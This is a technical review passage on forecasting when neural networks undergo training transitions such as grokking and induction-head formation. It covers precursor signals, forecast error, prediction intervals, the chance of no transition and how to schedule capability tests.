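Early work tried to predict whether a network would grok, not when. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on modular addition with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and measured how strongly the training loss oscillated in the first 400 steps. Across the combinations, the pattern of oscillation resembled that of validation accuracy after 10,000 steps. The match was imperfect because high learning rates increased the oscillations without directly leading to grokking. They compared hyperparameter settings rather than seeds, so the method does not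 predict when a given seed will grok.

Later papers proposed other signals, often without testing how well they forecast the transition. Salah and Yevick (2025), in *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, repeatedly switched off random units in a small network and measured how much the test accuracy varied. The variance rose at the onset of generalisation and fell once it was complete, so it mainly shows that grokking is under way. Structure in the network's internal representation of the numbers was faintly visible earlier, at epoch 300, while test accuracy began to rise at about epoch 450. Salah and Yevick do not report how accurately either signal indicates when the transition happens. A fall in the overall size of the weights is another popular signal, but *ILDR* (2026) notes that it usually comes at or after the transition.

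A signal can also come very early and still be a poor guide to the date. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* tracks a geometric measure that spiked before grokking in 11 runs on SCAN, a task of translating simple commands into actions. The paper relates the lead time to the grokking time by

lead time = 0.149 × (grokking time)^1.18,

with an R² of 0.990. But the runs used five learning rates, and their grokking times ranged from about 1,700 to 115,000 steps. Over such a wide range, a formula can have a high R² and still miss individual runs badly. For a run that groks at step 115,000, this one gives a lead time of about 140,000 steps, which would put the warning before the start of training. The measured lead time at that learning rate was about 112,000 steps. The fit also does not test whether, at a fixed learning rate, the spike comes earlier in the seeds that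 grok earlier.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, did score a forecast. Their signal, H, measures how evenly the activity in the network's last hidden layer spreads over different directions, from 0 for a single direction to 1 for all directions equally. In ten runs of a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97, H fell during the plateau and averaged 0.609 when the network grokked. They fitted the formula

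remaining steps ≈ 245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65

and report an R² of 0.543 and an error of 4.1%. These two figures measure different things, and neither shows how much of the seed spread the signal removes.

The R² of 0.543 describes how well the formula fits the 1,428 measurements, from all ten seeds, that were used to set its coefficients. Each run contributes many measurements, and the time left before grokking falls throughout the run. If all ten seeds had grokked at the same step, the step count alone would have given an R² of 1. Some of the 0.543 could therefore come from the passage of time within each run.

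The 4.1% is the error one step before grokking. It averaged 3.2% when Truong and colleagues fitted the formula to nine seeds and tested it on the tenth. The mean grokking time was 14,360 steps, so 4.1% is about 590 steps. A forecast at that point that the network would grok by the next check, at most 200 steps away, would have been more accurate. Some error remains because seeds grok at different values of H, from 0.584 to 0.654. When a seed groks at 0.654, the formula still predicts about 1,500 more steps.

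The formula's typical error over a whole run is a better guide. Truong and colleagues report a residual standard deviation of about 3,000 steps, a median relative error of 21%, and a 95% interval of about ±6,000 steps for an individual run. Their confidence interval for the mean grokking time implies a standard deviation of about 4,000 steps across the ten seeds. Using the entropy signal therefore seems to reduce the error somewhat below the floor for forecasts based on the setup alone. The comparison is rough because the 3,000-step figure combines forecasts made early and late in training.

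Their longer average warning of 12,370 steps is counted from the first measurement where the forecast was within 20% of the truth, which nobody could have identified until the run had grokked. The signal can also give false alarms. In a feed-forward network, H fell to 0.15, but test accuracy stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps.

### A precursor that dates induction heads

The best evidence that early measurements can beat the setup-only floor comes from Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the seed. The models became able to continue repeated sequences between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Howe used the formation of a previous-token head, which induction heads normally rely on, as an alarm:

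1. Measure how strongly the heads in the first layer attend to the previous token.
2. Raise the alarm when the highest score reaches 0.10.
3. Forecast the transition for 825 to 1,125 steps later.

The seeds' alarms came in almost the same order as their transitions (rank correlation 0.977). The median lead time was 975 steps, about 15% of the wait for the transition. Howe used half of the seeds to set the width of the forecast interval, and the interval contained the transition in all 15 of the other seeds.

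Thirty draws from a normal distribution span about 4.1 standard deviations on average, so the range of 1,750 steps suggests a standard deviation of about 430 steps, or a CV of 6% to 7%. The lead times had a range of 300 steps, which suggests a standard deviation of about 75. By this estimate, using the alarm removed about 97% of the variance in timing. A 90% interval based on the setup alone would be about 1,400 steps wide, nearly five times as wide as Howe's.

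However, the improvement came late, because the forecaster had no better information about the seed until the alarm went off, typically at around step 5,500. A threshold on the training loss ranked the seeds just as well, even though its median lead time was only 50 steps. Howe therefore argues for always reporting a forecast's correlation and lead time together.

Howe then fixed the rule in advance and tested it on new setups. The interval contained the transition in all ten runs of a wider model trained on less repetitive text, and in nine of ten runs on a different artificial language. The rule would have failed after a change that slowed training, because halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the transition.

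Across 80 runs with different settings, the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the transition time, with a median of 84%. This suggests a more general rule that the transition comes at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time. The rule held in all five runs of a further test at a new learning rate, and it also works for a setup that nobody has trained before. But it is much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, it predicts a transition between about steps 6,100 and 7,500, a range as wide as the interval based on the setup alone.

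A precursor can also form without the transition following. Howe trained models that could not develop induction heads, either because their text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. In the first artificial language, the alarm never sounded for such models. In another language, attending to the previous token was useful on its own, and the alarm sounded in all ten runs that could not learn to copy. These false alarms disappeared when the alarm also required an early improvement in copying. With only ten runs, though, the actual rate of false alarms could still be as high as 26%.

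The method also requires knowing the precursor. For grokking, Howe tested a forecaster that combined several signals, and it gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on new seeds. The warning collapsed when Howe altered training in ways that separated the size of the weights from generalisation. A fresh test showed that another signal, which had seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, was mostly detecting whether Howe had altered the training.

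Public language models support the order of events but can't be used to test their timing. In all five Pythia models that Howe examined, the previous-token head had formed by 1.07 billion tokens, and the ability to copy appeared by the next checkpoint, at 2.1 billion. The ten-seed versions of Pythia have the same gap between checkpoints, which is far too long to show a lead of 15%.

Attempts to predict final scores from early checkpoints have been less successful. Van der Wal and colleagues needed more than 80% of each run. In *The FID Lottery*, the ranking of image generators after 200,000 of two million steps correlated with the final ranking at only 0.39 to 0.61. If the scores are roughly normal, the early ranking accounts for 15% to 37% of the variance in final scores. However, a run whose final score is unpredictable can still acquire an ability at a predictable time.

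### Have forecasts reached the floor?

A formula that predicts timing from the settings alone cannot beat the setup-only floor, so the gap between its error and that floor shows how much a better formula could improve on it. Kataria tested one such formula for grokking by leaving out all the runs with one value of a setting, such as one network width, and predicting their timing from the other runs. Depending on which setting was used to split the runs, the median error was a factor of 1.43 to 1.58, and the 90th-percentile error was a factor of 2.48 to 3.36.

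With a seed CV of 8%, even a perfect formula would be off by a median factor of about 1.06. If both kinds of error are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, seed variation accounts for only about 2% of the formula's squared error. Nearly all the rest comes from the formula itself, so the seed spread is not the main limit on these forecasts. These figures exclude the censored runs.

The same formula would look much better in a setup whose timing varies more across seeds. The delays of Manir and Rupa's transformer vary so much that even a perfect formula would be off by a median factor of about 1.35, so an error of 1.43 would be close to the best possible.

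Aoyama and colleagues report how much of the variance their induction-head formula explains, but not its typical error in updates. The six setups they ran with three seeds each allow a rough estimate of that error. They fitted the formula separately to each seed's six transition times and report the average coefficients. The table compares the predictions from those coefficients with the average observed times.

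| Batch size × context size | Observed (updates) | Predicted (updates) | Error of the formula | Seed spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 64 | 20,300 | 17,800 | −12% | 15% |
| 16 × 256 | 6,700 | 7,900 | +17% | 16% |
| 16 × 1,024 | 3,200 | 3,500 | +8% | 7% |
| 16 × 2,048 | 2,900 | 2,300 | −19% | 2% |
| 128 × 1,024 | 970 | 1,310 | +35% | 5% |
| 512 × 1,024 | 810 | 680 | −16% | 8% |

The induction-head formula's error is about the same size as the seed spread in the first three setups and much larger in the other three. Its residuals, corrected for the three fitted coefficients, have a standard deviation of about 0.12 in base-10 logarithms (a factor of about 1.3), compared with about 0.04 (a factor of about 1.1) for the seeds. Six setups are too few for a precise estimate, but the formula seems closer to its floor than Kataria's is, with some room to improve.

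### An interval for one new run

Someone who plans to repeat one of these setups can skip the formula and use the earlier seeds directly. With batches of 16 sequences of 256 tokens, Aoyama and colleagues' three seeds have a mean of 3.828 and a standard deviation of 0.064 in base-10 logarithms. If the logarithms are normally distributed, the 95% interval for a new run is

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n),

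where s is the sample standard deviation and t comes from Student's t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in s. With three seeds, t is 4.30, so the interval is

3.828 ± 4.30 × 0.064 × 1.155 = 3.828 ± 0.318.

Converted back to updates, the range is about 3,200 to 14,000, a factor of about 2.1 above and below its center, although the three seeds typically differed by only 16%. The range is wide mostly because the true spread is unknown. If 3.828 and 0.064 were the true mean and standard deviation, the factor would be 10^(1.96 × 0.064), or 1.33.

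| What the forecaster has | Factor either way | 95% interval (updates) |
|---|---|---|
| Three seeds | 2.08 | 3,200–14,000 |
| Ten seeds with the same mean and standard deviation | 1.42 | 4,700–9,500 |
| The true mean and standard deviation | 1.33 | 5,000–9,000 |
| Three seeds, with the spread pooled over all six setups | 1.27 | 5,300–8,600 |

Pooling gives the narrowest interval because the average spread across the six setups is smaller than the spread in this one. Pooling is valid only if all six have the same true relative spread. A developer who can afford only one large run has to make a stronger assumption, that the spread measured in smaller models also applies to the large one.

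All four intervals also assume a normal distribution, an assumption that fails if some seeds form a late cluster. The range from the earliest to the latest of n previous runs is an alternative that works for a distribution of any shape. It will contain the next run with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 50% with three seeds, 82% with ten, and 95% with 39.

### Including the chance of no transition

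An interval computed from successful runs describes when the transition will happen if it happens. A complete forecast must also include the probability π that it happens. As in the earlier example of permanent failure, the chance of a transition by step t is π × F(t), where F(t) is the probability that a successful run transitions by step t.

In one experiment, Truong and colleagues disrupted the network's representations during training, and 28 of 30 seeds grokked within 50,000 steps. A forecast for a new seed should therefore include about a 7% chance that it will not have grokked by then. An interval that contains 95% of the successful runs would contain only about 89% of all runs.

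A few successes are weak evidence that failure is rare. If three out of three seeds make the transition, the true success rate could still be as low as 37%. The evidence is stronger for induction heads, which Aoyama and colleagues found in all 35 models they used to fit their formula. However, they had excluded the setups with the shortest contexts, where the heads never formed. The formula would still predict a transition time for such a setup, although the correct forecast is no transition.

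The forecast should also change while the run is in progress. If a run has not made the transition by step t, the probability that it never will is

(1 − π) / (1 − πF(t)).

Suppose that successful runs have the mean and standard deviation from the example above, and that one run in ten never makes the transition.

| Updates so far without a transition | Chance of a transition in the next 1,000 | Chance that it never comes |
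|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 18% | 10% |
| 6,000 | 43% | 12% |
| 7,000 | 54% | 22% |
| 8,000 | 42% | 48% |
| 9,000 | 15% | 82% |

If the run has not made the transition by update 9,000, it has probably failed. That conclusion depends heavily on the assumed distribution, because even a small group of seeds that transition very late would make a late transition much more likely.

### When to test for an ability

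These probabilities can help a developer decide when to test a model for a new ability during training. A single test at the predicted date is a poor plan. Even if that date is exactly the median, half of the runs that eventually gain the ability would not have it yet, and the others could have had it for some time.

Spreading the tests over the whole forecast interval is better. Since transition times tend to differ across seeds by a multiplicative factor, the gaps between tests can grow in proportion to the number of updates. If each test comes 10% later than the one before, about six tests cover the range from 5,000 to 9,000 updates, and about 16 cover the range from 3,200 to 14,000. Knowing the spread precisely therefore saves about ten tests per run. In this example, few tests are worth running before update 5,000, because only about 2% of the successful runs make the transition by then.

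A reliable precursor lets a developer schedule tests more efficiently. In Howe's first setup, a developer could measure attention to the previous token frequently and run most of the copying tests in the 300-step window in which the alarm predicts the transition. The developer would still need some regular tests, in case the model learns to copy without triggering the alarm or the alarm goes off and no transition follows.

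Testing should also continue after the model first passes. The smallest Pythia model Howe examined lost part of its induction ability later in training, and its best attention score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens.
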